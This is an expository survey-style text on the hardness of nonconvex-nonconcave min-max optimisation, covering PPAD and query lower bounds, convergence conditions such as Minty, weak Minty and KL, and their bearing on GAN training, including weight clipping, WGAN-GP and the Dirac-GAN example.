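Bernasconi and Castiglioni settled the question in February 2026 by proving that finding an ε-first-order Nash point of a smooth f on [0, 1]^d × [0, 1]^d is PPAD-hard, even if 1/ε, L, the range of f and its steepest slope are all polynomial in d. So no algorithm can find these points for every such f in time polynomial in d and 1/ε, unless every problem in PPAD can be solved in polynomial time.

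### Why one player cannot copy the other

Hardness proofs for general games often rely on imitation. One player chooses x and gets a higher payoff the closer x is to M(y), where M is a given map, while the other chooses y and gets a higher payoff the closer y is to x. At an equilibrium, x = M(y) and y = x, so x is a fixed point of M.

In a zero-sum game, anything that rewards one player for coming closer rewards the other for running away. Adding a penalty on the distance does not help either. With one variable per player, take

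f(x, y) = F(x)(x − y) + K(x − y)².

The slope in y is zero at y = x + F(x)/(2K). At that pair, the slope in x is −F(x)F′(x)/(2K). If F and F′ are at most 1 in size and K = 100, this slope is at most 0.005 in size. Almost every x therefore belongs to an approximately stationary pair, whether or not F(x) is close to zero. A large K brings the players together, but it also makes the effect of F too small to determine where they meet, as it was meant to.

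### Coding a circuit in distances

Bernasconi and Castiglioni give up on keeping x and y together and use the distance between them to store information. They start from Pure-Circuit, a PPAD-complete problem about a network of nodes. Each node must take the value 0, the value 1 or a third value that stands for "garbage". Each node is the output of exactly one gate, and there are two kinds of gate:

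- A NOR gate has two inputs. Its output must be 1 if both inputs are 0, and 0 if at least one input is 1. In all other cases any output will do.
- A PURIFY gate has one input and two outputs. If the input is 0 or 1, both outputs must copy it. If the input is garbage, at least one output must still be 0 or 1.

The circuit may contain loops. If a signal comes back negated after going around a loop, it can be neither 0 nor 1, so the garbage value is sometimes necessary. The problem would be trivial if every node could take this value, but the PURIFY gates prevent that.

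In the min-max problem, each node has a block of x variables and a block of y variables. The node's value is 0 if the squared distance between the two blocks is at most 3m, 1 if it is at least 3m + 1, and garbage in between, where m is the size of a second problem described below. For each node q, a smooth formula s_q computes the value q should have from the distances at the gate's inputs. The main part of the objective is the sum of s_q H_q over all nodes, where H_q depends only on the variables of node q.

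The simplest candidate for H_q, with one variable per player, is x + y. If s_q = 1, the minimising player lowers x to 0 and the maximising player raises y to 1, so the distance is as large as possible. If s_q = 0, the term disappears.

The distance at q is also an input to other gates, so moving x or y changes their signals. Near any given point, this acts like an extra term Δ(x − y)² in the objective, where Δ depends on the gates that q feeds. When s_q = 0, the extra term is harmless. The stationary pairs are those with x = y, as with (x − y)² on the unit square, so the node correctly counts as 0. But when s_q = 1, a large Δ can overwhelm H_q, just as K overwhelmed F.

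### Copies with guessed offsets

To nearly cancel Δ without knowing it, the construction gives each node n copies of its variables and adds a term M_i‖x_i − y_i‖² to the objective for the i-th copy. The offsets M_i are evenly spaced from a large negative number to a large positive one. The total coefficient of the squared distance in copy i is then M_i + Δ, which is small when M_i is close to −Δ. For example, if Δ = 7.3 and the offsets run from −50 to 50 in steps of 0.1, about 20 copies have a coefficient of absolute value at most 1. H_q can push the players apart in those copies.

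Adding copies also adds noise, because H_q is a sum over all copies and Δ depends on the H terms of the nodes further along the circuit. The proof therefore has to show that the range of the guesses grows faster than the noise. By the calculation with K, where the total coefficient is large, the gap between x and y is at most proportional to 1/|M_i + Δ|. Counting outwards from the best guess, these bounds shrink like 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, so their sum grows only like the logarithm of n, while the range of the offsets grows in proportion to n. Going from a thousand copies to a million doubles the bound on the noise but makes the range a thousand times as wide. For large enough n, some guesses are therefore always right.

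### Hiding failures in a second hard problem

The function H_q still has to push the players apart when s_q = 1. The bound on the noise holds only if H_q is zero whenever x = y, and no such function can always separate the players. Since H_q is constant along x = y, its slopes in x and y are opposite there, so GDA moves both players in the same direction. By Brouwer's theorem, this shared move has a fixed point with x = y, where the node counts as 0 although its signal is 1.

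Bernasconi and Castiglioni leave these unwanted pairs in the problem but make them hard to find. They choose

H_q = Σ_i (Dx_i + c)·(x_i − y_i),

where x_i and y_i are the m variables of each player in copy i, D is an m × m matrix and c is a vector. This is the objective from the coupled case with a linear F. If a copy has a good guess and its players sit close together, they can be stationary only near a point z at which every coordinate of Dz + c is close to zero or pushes z against a wall. Theorists call this a linear variational inequality, and finding such a z is itself PPAD-hard, even with a constant tolerance ρ.

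Now take any approximate solution of the whole min-max problem. There are two possibilities.

- In some copy, x_i solves the linear variational inequality, which is a solution to a PPAD-hard problem.
- No copy solves it. Then, at every node with signal 1, each well-guessed copy has a gap of at least ρ/10, summed over its coordinates. There are enough such copies to bring the squared distance above 3m + 1, so the node counts as 1. At a node with signal 0, at most two copies can have a sizeable gap, so the squared distance stays below 3m and the node counts as 0. Every gate works, and the distances give a solution to the Pure-Circuit problem.

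A fast method for the min-max problem would therefore always solve one of two PPAD-hard problems. Both encode the same End-of-a-Line instance, so a solution to either one solves that instance.

### From computing time to queries

PPAD-hardness limits computing time only if some problems in PPAD cannot be solved in polynomial time. A lower bound on queries needs no such assumption, but the February construction does not provide one. The wiring of a Pure-Circuit problem is visible, so a method with unlimited computing time could solve it without any queries. Such a method could solve the second problem with m + 1 queries, because these determine the linear map Dz + c.

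*Min-Max Optimization Requires Exponentially Many Queries*, from May 2026, replaces both ingredients. The circuit gets a new kind of gate that computes a secret function of its input bits, which a method can learn only by querying the gate. The gate has to be correct only when all its inputs are proper bits, so the circuit still tolerates inputs that aren't. The copies now hide a smooth map whose fixed points are hard to find, instead of the linear map. The difficulty of both derives from a 1989 theorem of Michael Hirsch, Papadimitriou and Stephen Vavasis, which states that finding an approximate fixed point of a map on the d-dimensional hypercube can take a number of evaluations exponential in d, even at constant accuracy.

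The resulting theorem concerns functions f on [0, 1]^d × [0, 1]^d for which both f and its gradient change by at most the distance moved. For some tolerance ε that shrinks only polynomially in d, any algorithm that always finds an ε-first-order Nash point needs at least 2^(d^c) queries on some such f, where c is a positive constant. This bound holds even if the algorithm has unlimited computation between queries and can query second derivatives, or derivatives of any fixed order. For the corresponding minimisation problem, projected gradient descent needs only order 1/ε² queries.

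### Quadratic polynomials are hard too

The problem remains hard for simpler functions than those in these proofs, which contain circuits or secret gates. *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization for Quadratic Polynomials* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues, June 2026) shows that the problem on the hypercube is PPAD-hard, at a tolerance that shrinks polynomially in d, even when f is a sum of products of at most two different variables and each variable appears in at most three terms. Such an f is linear in each variable separately but is neither convex in x nor concave in y, because a product such as x₁x₂ curves downwards along x₁ = −x₂ and upwards along x₁ = x₂.

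Their construction replaces the formulas s_q with extra variables. To read the value of a node u, for example, the objective includes the term

v(3m − ‖x^u − y^u‖²),

where x^u and y^u are the node's blocks and the minimising player controls v. That player sets v to 1 if the squared distance is above 3m and to 0 if it is below. For a NOR gate with input readings v and v′, a second term δw(v + v′ − 1/2) with a small weight δ makes the minimising player set w to 1 exactly when both readings are 0. A third term δ²wH_q, with a still smaller weight, passes the result on. The weights ensure that later terms cannot disturb the variables that earlier ones have fixed.

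These terms multiply up to three variables, so one more step is necessary. Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues (2026), in *The Computational Complexity of Team Zero-Sum Games*, who proved the quadratic result independently in the same month, use the fact that any product of three variables is a combination of cubes:

24abc = (a + b + c)³ − (a + b − c)³ − (a − b + c)³ − (−a + b + c)³.

For t ≥ 0, the cube t³ is close to the highest of its tangent lines 3p²t − 2p³, taken over a fine grid of points p. If the maximising player distributes one unit of weight over these lines, a stationary choice puts the weight on the highest lines, which have p near t. Each term of the weighted sum multiplies at most two variables, a weight and t, and the sum's slope in t is close to 3t², the slope of the cube. Replacing the cube with this sum therefore leaves the slopes in the other variables almost unchanged.

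Anagnostides and colleagues connect this to games between teams whose members share a payoff but cannot coordinate, like partners in bridge. With one player on each side, linear programming finds an equilibrium quickly. With two or more players against one, finding one is CLS-complete when the tolerance is exponentially small. With two players on each side, it is PPAD-complete even when the tolerance shrinks only polynomially.

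Quadratic problems are hard only in computing time. The gradient of a quadratic function f of 2d variables is a linear map plus a constant, so 2d + 1 gradient queries determine the gradient everywhere. No known method then computes a solution quickly for every such f.

### One variable per player

A single player who minimises over one variable in [0, 1] can find a stationary point by bisection. If the descent direction at 0 or 1 points out of the interval, that end is stationary. If the slope is negative at the left end of an interval and positive at the right end, it must be zero somewhere in between, and one query at the midpoint halves the interval. A tolerance of one in a million takes about 20 queries.

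In October 2026, Kalavasis and colleagues proved that no deterministic method is this fast when each player has one variable. For every such method, there is a function on the unit square, whose smoothness constant does not depend on ε, on which the method needs order 1/√ε queries to find a pair that one GDA step moves by at most ε. For ε-first-order Nash points, the same argument gives a lower bound of only order 1/ε^{1/3}.

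The construction uses a larger square divided into small tiles. In most tiles f equals x − y plus a constant, so GDA drifts down and to the left. A path of special tiles runs through the others, starting in the bottom left corner and moving only right or up. The tiles are designed so that the only approximate GDA fixed point lies at the end of the path.

The lower bound comes from an adversary who draws the path while the method is searching. When the method queries a tile straight ahead of the path's end, the adversary bends the path at the nearest safe row or column before that tile, or a little beyond it, and answers accordingly. When the method queries a tile elsewhere, the adversary declares it background unless it is already on the path, and avoids turning in its row or column. Each query forces the path forward by only about one tile on average. Until the number of queries is comparable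 to the number of tiles along a side, the adversary can still finish the path in two ways that agree with every answer so far but end in different places, so any pair the method returns is wrong for one of them.

The same tiles can encode End-of-Potential-Line, which makes the problem CLS-hard. Because the paths never go left or down, they can represent a line only if a potential rises along it, so the proof does not give PPAD-hardness. The encoding needs an exponentially fine grid and therefore an exponentially small tolerance. The hardness result thus rules out methods whose running time is polynomial in the number of digits of accuracy, unless every problem in CLS can be solved in polynomial time.

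### How far the lower bounds reach

At moderate accuracy, problems with one variable per player are easy in practice. On the unit square, the distance that one GDA step moves a point is Lipschitz with constant 2 + L. An exact fixed point exists, so a fine enough grid must contain an approximate one. With L = 1 and ε = 0.01, checking about 45,000 grid points is enough. In general, this grid search takes order 1/ε² queries, far more than the lower bound of 1/√ε. It is also unknown whether the two-variable problem is PPAD-hard or has a potential function that nobody has found.

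Grid search is impractical when the number of variables d is large, but the known exponential lower bounds apply only when the tolerance ε shrinks as d grows. *Min-Max Optimization Requires Exponentially Many Queries* leaves open whether roughly d^(1/ε) queries would suffice for a fixed tolerance. At ε = 0.1 that would be d¹⁰ queries, which is polynomial in d but still impractical. For quadratic objectives whose variables are probabilities, known enumeration techniques take somewhat less than exponential time at a fixed tolerance.

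The bounds also describe growth and imply very little about problems of any particular size. In the May construction, the number of copies is more than 10⁶⁴ times m¹⁰, where m is the number of nodes in the circuit, and each player has m² variables per copy. The circuit needs 2^(c·m^{1/3}) queries for some constant c, so the exponent grows only like d^{1/36}, which rises from about 1.5 at a million variables to about 2.2 at a trillion. These numbers are probably far from the best possible, but no theorem yet implies that a min-max problem with a million variables requires an infeasible number of queries.

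### Does hardness explain unstable training?

Bernasconi and Castiglioni argue that the computational hardness of min-max problems is a natural explanation for the instability that researchers have long reported when training GANs and adversarially robust networks. Many researchers blame nonconvexity instead, but nonconvex minimisation is tractable in the sense of the first subsection, and standard methods routinely train large networks by minimisation. Daskalakis and colleagues had already contrasted the oscillating, sometimes diverging runs in min-max training with the reliable behaviour of gradient methods in minimisation. Anagnostides and colleagues make a similar claim about team games, where earlier work had shown that some natural learning algorithms fail to converge even with two players on each side.

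The query bound applies to GDA, two-timescale GDA, extragradient and every other method that relies on gradients, so no choice of step sizes or added correction can make one of them converge quickly on every smooth function over a box. Any claim that such a method always converges quickly must rely on some special property of f, stated or not.

Hardness does not necessarily explain why a particular training run is unstable. In the penalty game, GDA circles the saddle point forever, although the problem is about as easy as a min-max problem can be, and extragradient steps stop the cycling. A computer can solve a small team game by brute force, so if a learning algorithm cycles there, the cause is the algorithm's dynamics. Hardness would explain only why no fast replacement works on all such games.

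Worst-case bounds have also been poor predictors of how neural networks train. Chewi's lower bound shows that getting close to the global minimum of a general function over a hypercube takes exponentially many queries, yet gradient descent routinely trains large networks to a low loss, so the functions that arise in training are evidently not the worst cases. Practitioners also stop at moderate accuracy, which the min-max bounds don't cover. The hardness papers are theoretical, and none of them shows that the objective of a GAN or of adversarial training contains anything like a hidden circuit.

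Experiments could help distinguish the two explanations. If rotation between the players causes the trouble, corrected steps, averaging or unequal step sizes should help across many networks and datasets. If hardness causes it, changes to the method should help only erratically, and reliable progress should come from changing f itself, for example by adding curvature or restricting the players. The hardness theorems cannot show which explanation is right, because they concern the worst function in a class rather than the particular functions that networks and data produce in training.

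## Conditions under which nonconvex-nonconcave problems can be solved

The exponential lower bound means that no method can be fast on every smooth function over a box. A guarantee for nonconvex-nonconcave problems must therefore apply only near a solution, assume more about f, or allow very long runs. The local case shows the behavior of GDA most directly.

### Where GDA is stable

The second derivatives of f determine whether GDA settles at a game-stationary pair inside the box. Suppose that each player has one variable. Let a and c be the second derivatives in x and in y, and b the mixed one. If x takes steps of size α and y takes steps of size τα, then for small enough α GDA converges from every nearby start if

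a − τc > 0 and b² − ac > 0.

If either difference is negative, GDA started at almost any point near the pair moves away from it. A saddle point with a > 0 and c < 0 passes this test for every step ratio τ, but other pairs can pass it too. The table applies the test to the pair (0, 0).

| f(x, y) | GDA converges to (0, 0) if | What (0, 0) is |
|---|---|---|
| xy | never | a saddle point |
| −x² + 5xy − y² | τ > 1 | a local minimax point, not a saddle point |
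| 2x² + 5xy + y² | τ < 2 | the worst y for the maximising player |
| −x² + 2xy | never | a local minimax point, not a saddle point |

For the third function, GDA with both step sizes at 0.1 converges to (0, 0) because of the interaction between the players. Since f(0, y) = y², the maximising player would gain from any change in y at this limit. The duality gap there is 1 on the square [−1, 1]².

A large τ removes such cases. The stable pairs are then essentially those with c < 0 and a − b²/c > 0, where a − b²/c is the curvature of the worst case that the minimising player faces. *Beyond Second-Order Stationarity* (Hu and Simchi-Levi, 2026) restates the version for many variables, which Jin and colleagues used to prove local stability.

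The last function fails the test for every τ because c = 0. Hu and Simchi-Levi designed a method that also reaches points of this kind. It pulls y towards a slowly moving copy of y, which damps the motion. After each step, it compares f at the new y with f at a random y nearby, and moves to the random y if that raises f by more than a threshold. The method converges from nearby starts if the matrix of second derivatives is nonsingular and the maximising player can answer any small move in x with a move of proportional size. Their theorem for distant starts relies on random restarts and applies to unconstrained problems.

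### Cycles that contain no stationary pair

As in Mourrat's counterexample, GDA can circle forever at a distance from a stable saddle point. Pethick, Latafat and colleagues (2023), in *Escaping limit cycles*, give the example

f(x, y) = xy + ψ(x) − ψ(y), with ψ(t) = t²/3 − t⁴/3 + 2t⁶/21,

where x and y lie between −4/3 and 4/3. The saddle point (0, 0) is the only game-stationary pair in the box, and GDA converges to it from nearby. In continuous time, the squared distance from the centre changes at the rate −2(xψ′(x) + yψ′(y)). On the circle of radius √1.5, about 1.22, this rate is positive at every point. A path that starts outside the circle can therefore never enter it, and it keeps moving around a region that contains no stationary pair.

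Pethick and colleagues cite Hsieh, Mertikopoulos and Cevher, who showed that many methods, including extragradient with shrinking steps, can converge to such cycles. A global guarantee needs an assumption that rules out these cycles.

### Minty's condition

Let F(z) = (∇ₓf(z), −∇ᵧf(z)) as before, so that GDA steps along −F(z). The Minty condition requires a pair z\* in the box such that

F(z)·(z − z\*) ≥ 0 for every z in the box.

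In other words, the GDA step never points away from z\*. Every convex-concave function satisfies this condition, with a saddle point as z\*. Conversely, any z\* that satisfies it is a saddle point, because with y fixed at y\*, f never falls as x moves away from x\*, and the same argument works for y. The function (x − y)² has no saddle point on the unit square, so it fails the condition.

A function can satisfy the condition without being convex-concave. Let g(t) = t²/(1 + t²), which curves downwards for |t| above 0.58, and take f = g(x) + xy − g(y) on [−2, 2]². With z\* = (0, 0), the contributions of xy cancel, leaving

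F(z)·z = xg′(x) + yg′(y) ≥ 0.08 ‖z‖².

This condition is stronger than Minty's, and it is enough for projected simultaneous GDA to converge. As with functions that are strongly convex in x and strongly concave in y, each step multiplies the squared distance to the saddle point z\* by at most 1 − 2ηm + η²L², where m = 0.08 and L = 2.5 here. With η = 0.0128, the squared distance shrinks by at least 0.1 per cent per step from every starting point in the box.

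If only the plain condition holds, GDA can still fail, as it does on xy, but extragradient works. Without constraints, its proof uses the condition only at the trial point and gives

‖z′ − z\*‖² ≤ ‖z − z\*‖² − η²(1 − η²L²) ‖F(z)‖².

With step size η = 1/(√2 L), at least one of the first 4L²R²/ε² iterates has a gradient of length at most ε, where R is the distance from the starting point to z\*.

Anagnostides, Farina and colleagues (2025), in *A Polynomial-Time Algorithm for Variational Inequalities under the Minty Condition*, reduce the dependence on accuracy from 1/ε² to a power of log(1/ε). Their algorithm keeps an ellipsoid that contains every possible z\*. If the centre is not approximately stationary, a trial step from it yields a plane that cuts away part of the ellipsoid. If the ellipsoid becomes too small, the algorithm can produce a proof that no z\* exists, so it returns either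 an approximate first-order Nash point or a proof that the assumption fails.

### Weak Minty

The function of Pethick and colleagues fails the Minty condition. At (1, 0), the GDA direction is (0.095, 1), which points slightly away from the saddle point. Diakonikolas, Daskalakis and Jordan (2020), in *Efficient Methods for Structured Nonconvex-Nonconcave Min-Max Optimization*, relax the condition to

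F(z)·(z − z\*) ≥ −r ‖F(z)‖²,

so steps may point away from z\*, but only slightly where the gradient is small.

The EG+ method takes a trial step of size 1/L and then an actual step of size q/L, where q < 1. Without constraints, each actual step lowers the squared distance to z\* by at least (q/L)·((1 − q)/L − 2r)·‖F(w)‖², where w is the trial point, so the method makes progress whenever r < (1 − q)/(2L). Pethick and colleagues prove that for larger r the method fails on some function. They also extend the method to constraints and to every r below 1/(2L), with an iteration count of order 1/ε².

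Their example needs r of about 0.12, which is below the limit 1/(2L) of about 0.165, so the guarantee applies from any starting point in the box, including the region where GDA circles. A similar function by Hsieh and colleagues needs r of at least 0.478, but its limit is about 0.04, so the guarantee does not apply. In simulations on that function, three corrected methods ended on a cycle, while a fourth, which lengthens its steps where the curvature allows, converged.

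Negative comonotonicity is a stronger assumption that applies the same inequality to the differences between any two pairs, not only to differences from z\*. Under this assumption, *Fast Extra Gradient Methods for Smooth Structured Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Problems* (2021) reduces the count to order 1/ε. When there is noise, the guarantee under the weak condition in *Next-Generation Iterative Algorithms for Large-Scale Min-Max Optimization* (2025) requires batches that grow in proportion to the number of steps, so doubling the number of steps quadruples the number of samples.

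### Growth conditions in y

Growth conditions restrict a single player. The Kurdyka–Łojasiewicz (KL) condition generalises the PL condition and requires

C (Φ(x) − f(x, y))^θ ≤ s(x, y) for all x and y,

where C > 0 and 0 < θ < 1 are constants and s is the strict game-stationarity score of y. Without constraints, the PL condition is the case θ = 1/2. Like the PL condition, the KL condition keeps the maximising player from getting stuck at a poor choice.

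An example on [−1, 1]² is f = cos 3x − (y − x)² − 3 sin²(y − x), which is not convex in x, and not concave in y when |y − x| exceeds about 0.96. Its slope in y is zero only at the best reply, y = x, and f satisfies the PL condition in y with μ of about 0.23. Some simple functions that are concave in y fail the KL condition. For example, when f = xy with y in [−1, 1], the score can be |x| while the gap is 2|x|, so no θ below 1 works as x approaches zero.

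Doubly smoothed optimistic GDA (Zheng et al., 2025) works on any closed, bounded, convex sets, including boxes. It pulls both x and y towards slowly moving copies and corrects each gradient with the previous one. If either player satisfies the KL condition with exponent θ, the method finds an ε-game-stationary point in order 1/ε² steps when θ is at most 1/2, and in order 1/ε^{4θ} steps otherwise. Users who do not know θ, or which player satisfies the condition, can use one universal set of step sizes and need order 1/ε⁴ steps.

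*A first-order method for constrained nonconvex-nonconcave minimax optimization* (Lu and Wang, 2025) requires the KL inequality only where y is already nearly optimal. One example in the paper is f = −x² sin y, with x between 1 and 2 and y between 0 and about 1.94. For every x, f is largest at y = 0, but its slope in y also vanishes at y = π/2, where f is smallest, so the KL inequality fails globally. The local condition holds for y up to π/6. Gradient ascent from any y above π/2 would end at the upper bound on y, where f is about −0.93x² instead of 0.

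At each step, the method approximately solves the maximisation, starting from the previous y, and then updates x. For θ = 1/2, it needs about 1/ε² gradient evaluations, up to logarithmic factors, if the nearly optimal region does not shrink along the way. For θ = 3/4, the count rises to 1/ε¹⁰. Dong, Yao and Zhang (2026) point out in *Obtaining Game-Stationary Points for Smooth Nonconvex—Nonconcave Minimax Problems via First-Order Methods* that such guarantees require a nearly optimal initial y.

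### A penalty that restores a potential

Dong, Yao and Zhang turn the two-player problem into a minimisation problem. For a constant p > L, they minimise

f(x, y) + ρ [ maxᵥ { f(x, v) − (p/2)‖v − y‖² } − f(x, y) ]

over both x and y. The bracket is never negative, and it is zero exactly where the slope of f in y is zero. Gradient descent on this function lowers its value at every step, so the potential that two-player problems lack is back.

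Stationary points of the new function need not be stationary for f. To rule out those that are not, the theorem assumes that, near points where the gradient in y vanishes, moving from y to the best v changes that gradient by at least a fixed multiple of the distance moved. This holds if the matrix of second derivatives in y is nonsingular at all such points. The theorem also assumes that the points where the new function is low all lie in one bounded set. It then guarantees an ε-game-stationary point after O(1/ε²) gradient evaluations, up to logarithmic factors.

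The assumption fails for xy, whose slope in y does not depend on y. It allows stationary points to be minima in y, so the method may stop where the maximising player has chosen badly. In one example, an adversary chooses a label between −5 and 5 to make a regression error large. The guarantee covers a stationary pair with value 0, although the adversary could reach 12.5. The main theorem covers only unconstrained problems. An extension restricts y to a set such as a ball, but its assumptions exclude sets with corners, and therefore boxes in two or more dimensions.

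### STay-ON-the-Ridge

*STAY-ON-the-Ridge* (Daskalakis, Golowich and colleagues, 2022) requires no conditions on the overall shape of f. Its algorithm starts at the corner (0, …, 0) of the unit hypercube and, one coordinate at a time, reaches points where the coordinate's slope is either zero or pushes it against a boundary it already touches.

For f(x, y) = (x − 1/2)(y − 1/2) on the unit square, the GDA direction is 1/2 − y in x and x − 1/2 in y.

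1. At (0, 0), x wants to rise and can. The algorithm increases x until it reaches the wall at (1, 0), where x is in order.
2. Now y wants to rise. The algorithm increases y with x held at the wall. At (1, 1/2) the slope in x reaches zero, and any further rise in y would put x out of order.
3. From here the algorithm keeps the slope in x at zero instead of keeping x at the wall. This fixes y at 1/2, so the algorithm moves x to the left. At (1/2, 1/2) the slope in y is zero too, and the algorithm stops at the saddle point.

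At (1, 1/2), GDA would increase y and continue circling. In general, the algorithm follows curves on which chosen partial derivatives stay at zero, which requires second derivatives. If such a curve reaches the boundary of the box too early, the algorithm may return to an earlier coordinate, so coordinates that satisfied the solution conditions can stop satisfying them.

The proof uses the End-of-a-Line argument because no quantity improves steadily along the algorithm's path. The path's finitely many turning points serve as the vertices, and the starting corner is the known end of a line. The path can stop only at an exact game-stationary pair. The theorem assumes that certain matrices of second derivatives are nonsingular wherever the corresponding first derivatives are zero, and it excludes some ties at the boundary of the box. The paper argues heuristically that small random changes to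 a problem ensure both conditions.

The lower bound still holds because the path can be exponentially long. With all constants set to 1, the paper's bound on the number of points where ten partial derivatives are all zero is about 40,000. For twenty partial derivatives, it is about 4 × 10¹⁴. The algorithm can also return a poor solution. On (x − y)², it stops immediately at (0, 0), where x gives the largest possible maximum over y.

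### Checking the conditions for a neural network

The global KL condition fails for many networks. Suppose the maximising player controls the weights (a, b) of a network with output a·tanh(bs). At a = b = 0 the objective's gradient in (a, b) is zero whatever the data, although other weights would usually give a higher objective value. The same happens with many hidden units. The local condition avoids this problem, but verifying it requires knowing the maximum. If y is a change to an input, a user can test the global condition by running gradient ascent from several starting points. Two runs that stop at clearly different values refute the condition for practical purposes, but agreement between runs does not prove that it holds.

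Anagnostides, Farina and colleagues prove that deciding whether the Minty condition holds for general variational inequalities is coNP-complete, so a fast test is very unlikely to exist. Their ellipsoid-based algorithm can certify that the condition fails, but for a million weights it needs a matrix with a trillion entries.

For networks, a symmetry argument casts strong doubt on the Minty condition. Swapping two hidden units together with their weights does not change a network's output, so swapping them in one Minty point gives another. The Minty points form a convex set, so the average over all orderings is also a Minty point, and therefore a saddle point. In that average, all hidden units in a layer have identical weights. If the Minty condition held, a wide network could therefore do no better in the worst case than one whose hidden units in each layer are identical. This argument does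 not apply to the weak Minty condition, because its reference point need not be a saddle point. But the weak condition allows only r < 1/(2L), a very small margin for a network with sharp curvature.

The nonsingularity test of Dong, Yao and Zhang fails for networks with piecewise linear units. Doubling a unit's incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones leaves the output unchanged, so stationary points lie on curves, and the second derivative along these curves is zero. Their weaker assumption about slopes may still hold, but checking a sample of points cannot confirm it.

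A user can still run any of these methods without checking its assumptions, because the game-stationarity score of the result is valid either way.

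## Generative adversarial networks

In a generative adversarial network, x is the list of weights of the generator, a network that turns random noise z into an image Gₓ(z). The maximising player's y is the list of weights of the discriminator, which gives each image u a score Dᵧ(u). If a high score means that the image looks fake, the original objective is

f(x, y) = E[ ℓ(Dᵧ(Gₓ(z))) ] + E[ ℓ(−Dᵧ(u)) ], with ℓ(t) = −log(1 + e⁻ᵗ).

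The first average is over random noise and the second is over real images. Since ℓ is increasing, the discriminator raises f by giving generated images high scores and real images low scores, and the generator lowers f by producing images with low scores. If the generator reproduces the data exactly, the discriminator's optimal strategy is to score every image 0, which gives f = −2 log 2, or about −1.39.

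### Which assumptions a GAN meets

The function ℓ is concave, so f is concave in the scores. It is concave in the discriminator's weights only if the scores are linear in them, for example when training adjusts only the last layer. Concavity can fail with just two layers. Suppose D(u) = y₁y₂u, all real data sit at u = 0, and the generator always outputs 1. Then f = ℓ(y₁y₂) − log 2, which curves upwards near zero along the line y₁ = y₂. The two-timescale theorems for nonconvex-concave problems therefore do not cover deep discriminators.

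Networks built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and the input itself otherwise, are not smooth. Networks built from smooth units can also lack a finite smoothness constant. In the two-layer example, the second derivative of f in y₁ is −y₂²/4 at y₁ = 0, so a smoothness constant exists only if the weights are bounded, and most GANs leave them unbounded.

The value function Φ(x) lies between −1.39 and 0 for every generator, because f is never positive and the discriminator can always score every sample 0, which gives f ≈ −1.39. Δ in the convergence rates is therefore at most 1.39.

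Many GANs are not minimax problems. If the discriminator gives a generated image a score of 5, marking it as obviously fake, the slope of ℓ is only 0.007, so the generator learns almost nothing from that image. The usual remedy is the non-saturating loss, with which the generator maximises ℓ(−D) instead of minimising ℓ(D). This raises the slope at a score of 5 to 0.993, but the two players' objectives are no longer exactly opposed.

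### Weight clipping, a literal box

*Wasserstein GAN* (Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou, 2017) constrains the maximising player's weights to a box. Its objective drops ℓ and is the difference between the average scores of generated and real images. After each ascent step, the algorithm clips every weight of the discriminator, called the critic, to [−0.01, 0.01]. The critic takes five steps for every generator step, and the generator's weights are unconstrained.

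Wasserstein GAN uses the optimiser RMSProp, which divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of the gradient's size. Clipping is still the correct projection, because it gives the nearest point of a box even when each coordinate has its own scale of distance. When a gradient keeps its size and sign, each step is about as long as the learning rate of 0.00005, so a weight needs about 400 steps to cross the interval [-0.01, 0.01].

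The box was meant to limit how fast the critic's score changes from one image to another. The earth mover's distance between two distributions is the smallest average distance that probability must be moved to turn one into the other. It also equals the largest difference in average score between the two distributions, taken over critics whose score changes by at most the distance between images. All critics in the box share some limit K on this rate of change, so Φ(x) approximates K times the earth mover's distance if the network can represent a good enough critic.

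The earth mover's distance still gives the generator a useful gradient when the classic loss does not. If all real data sit at 0 and the generator always outputs x, the earth mover's distance is |x|. With the best possible discriminator, the classic loss has the same value for every x other than 0, so its gradient there is zero.

Arjovsky and colleagues called clipping a "clearly terrible way" to impose the limit. With a large box, weights take a long time to reach their bounds, and with a small one, gradients can vanish in deep networks. They kept it because it was simple and already worked well. Gulrajani, Ahmed and colleagues (2017), in *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs*, documented two failures:

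- **Weights at the walls.** On toy data, clipping pushed the critic's weights towards the two ends of their interval, and the critic learned a very crude approximation of the best function. *On the regularization of Wasserstein GANs* (2017) explains why: hardly any ReLU networks in the box use the full rate of change that the box allows, so the best critic is almost never among them.
- **Exploding or vanishing gradients.** In a 12-layer critic, gradients grew or shrank exponentially from layer to layer at each of the three clipping ranges tested, 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001.

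The second failure can arise because the same box imposes very different limits on networks of different widths. If every weight is 0.01, a layer of 200 units doubles a signal that is equal across units, while a layer of 50 halves it. Over twelve layers, the signal grows by a factor of 4,096 in the wider network and shrinks by the same factor in the narrower one.

Gulrajani and colleagues removed the box and subtracted a penalty, 10(‖∇D‖ − 1)², from the critic's objective, where ∇D is the gradient of the score with respect to the image. They evaluated the penalty at random points on the lines between real and generated images. They trained 200 randomly chosen architectures on small ImageNet pictures with both this method, WGAN-GP, and the standard GAN loss. A method succeeded on an architecture if the Inception score, which is higher for recognisable and varied images, exceeded a threshold.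 At a threshold of 5, WGAN-GP alone succeeded on 147 architectures, both methods on 42, neither on 11, and the standard loss alone on none. Without the box, however, Brouwer's theorem no longer guarantees a game-stationary pair.

### One parameter per player

Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018), in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?*, reduced a GAN to two numbers. In their Dirac-GAN, all real data sit at 0, the generator always outputs x, and the discriminator's score is D(u) = yu. The objective becomes

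f(x, y) = ℓ(xy) − log 2,

which is close to xy/2 plus a constant near the solution (0, 0). One step of simultaneous GDA multiplies the squared distance to (0, 0) by 1 + η²ℓ′(xy)², so the iterates move outwards at every step, as they do on xy.

While x is positive, the discriminator's slope y grows and pushes the generator towards 0. The slope is steepest when x reaches 0, so the generator overshoots. The slope then has to change sign before it can push the generator back, which produces the cycle.

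With the Wasserstein loss and a critic slope clipped to [−1, 1], the Dirac-GAN is exactly f = xy with x free, so the box does not stop the cycling. Mescheder and colleagues prove that this training does not, in general, converge with a fixed learning rate and a fixed number of critic steps per generator step. Five small critic steps per generator step act like a step-size ratio of 5, so by the earlier estimate √(α/β), x swings about 0.45 to either side of the solution.

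Training with the non-saturating loss converges in continuous time, but very slowly. Averaging the inward pull over one lap around the solution gives a distance that shrinks like √(8/t) after time t. With simultaneous steps of size 0.1, the outward push from the finite step size balances this pull at a distance of about 0.45, and the iterates get no closer.

Mescheder and colleagues fix the cycle with a penalty on the discriminator's gradient at real images, known as R1:

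R1 = (γ/2) E[ ‖∇D(u)‖² ].

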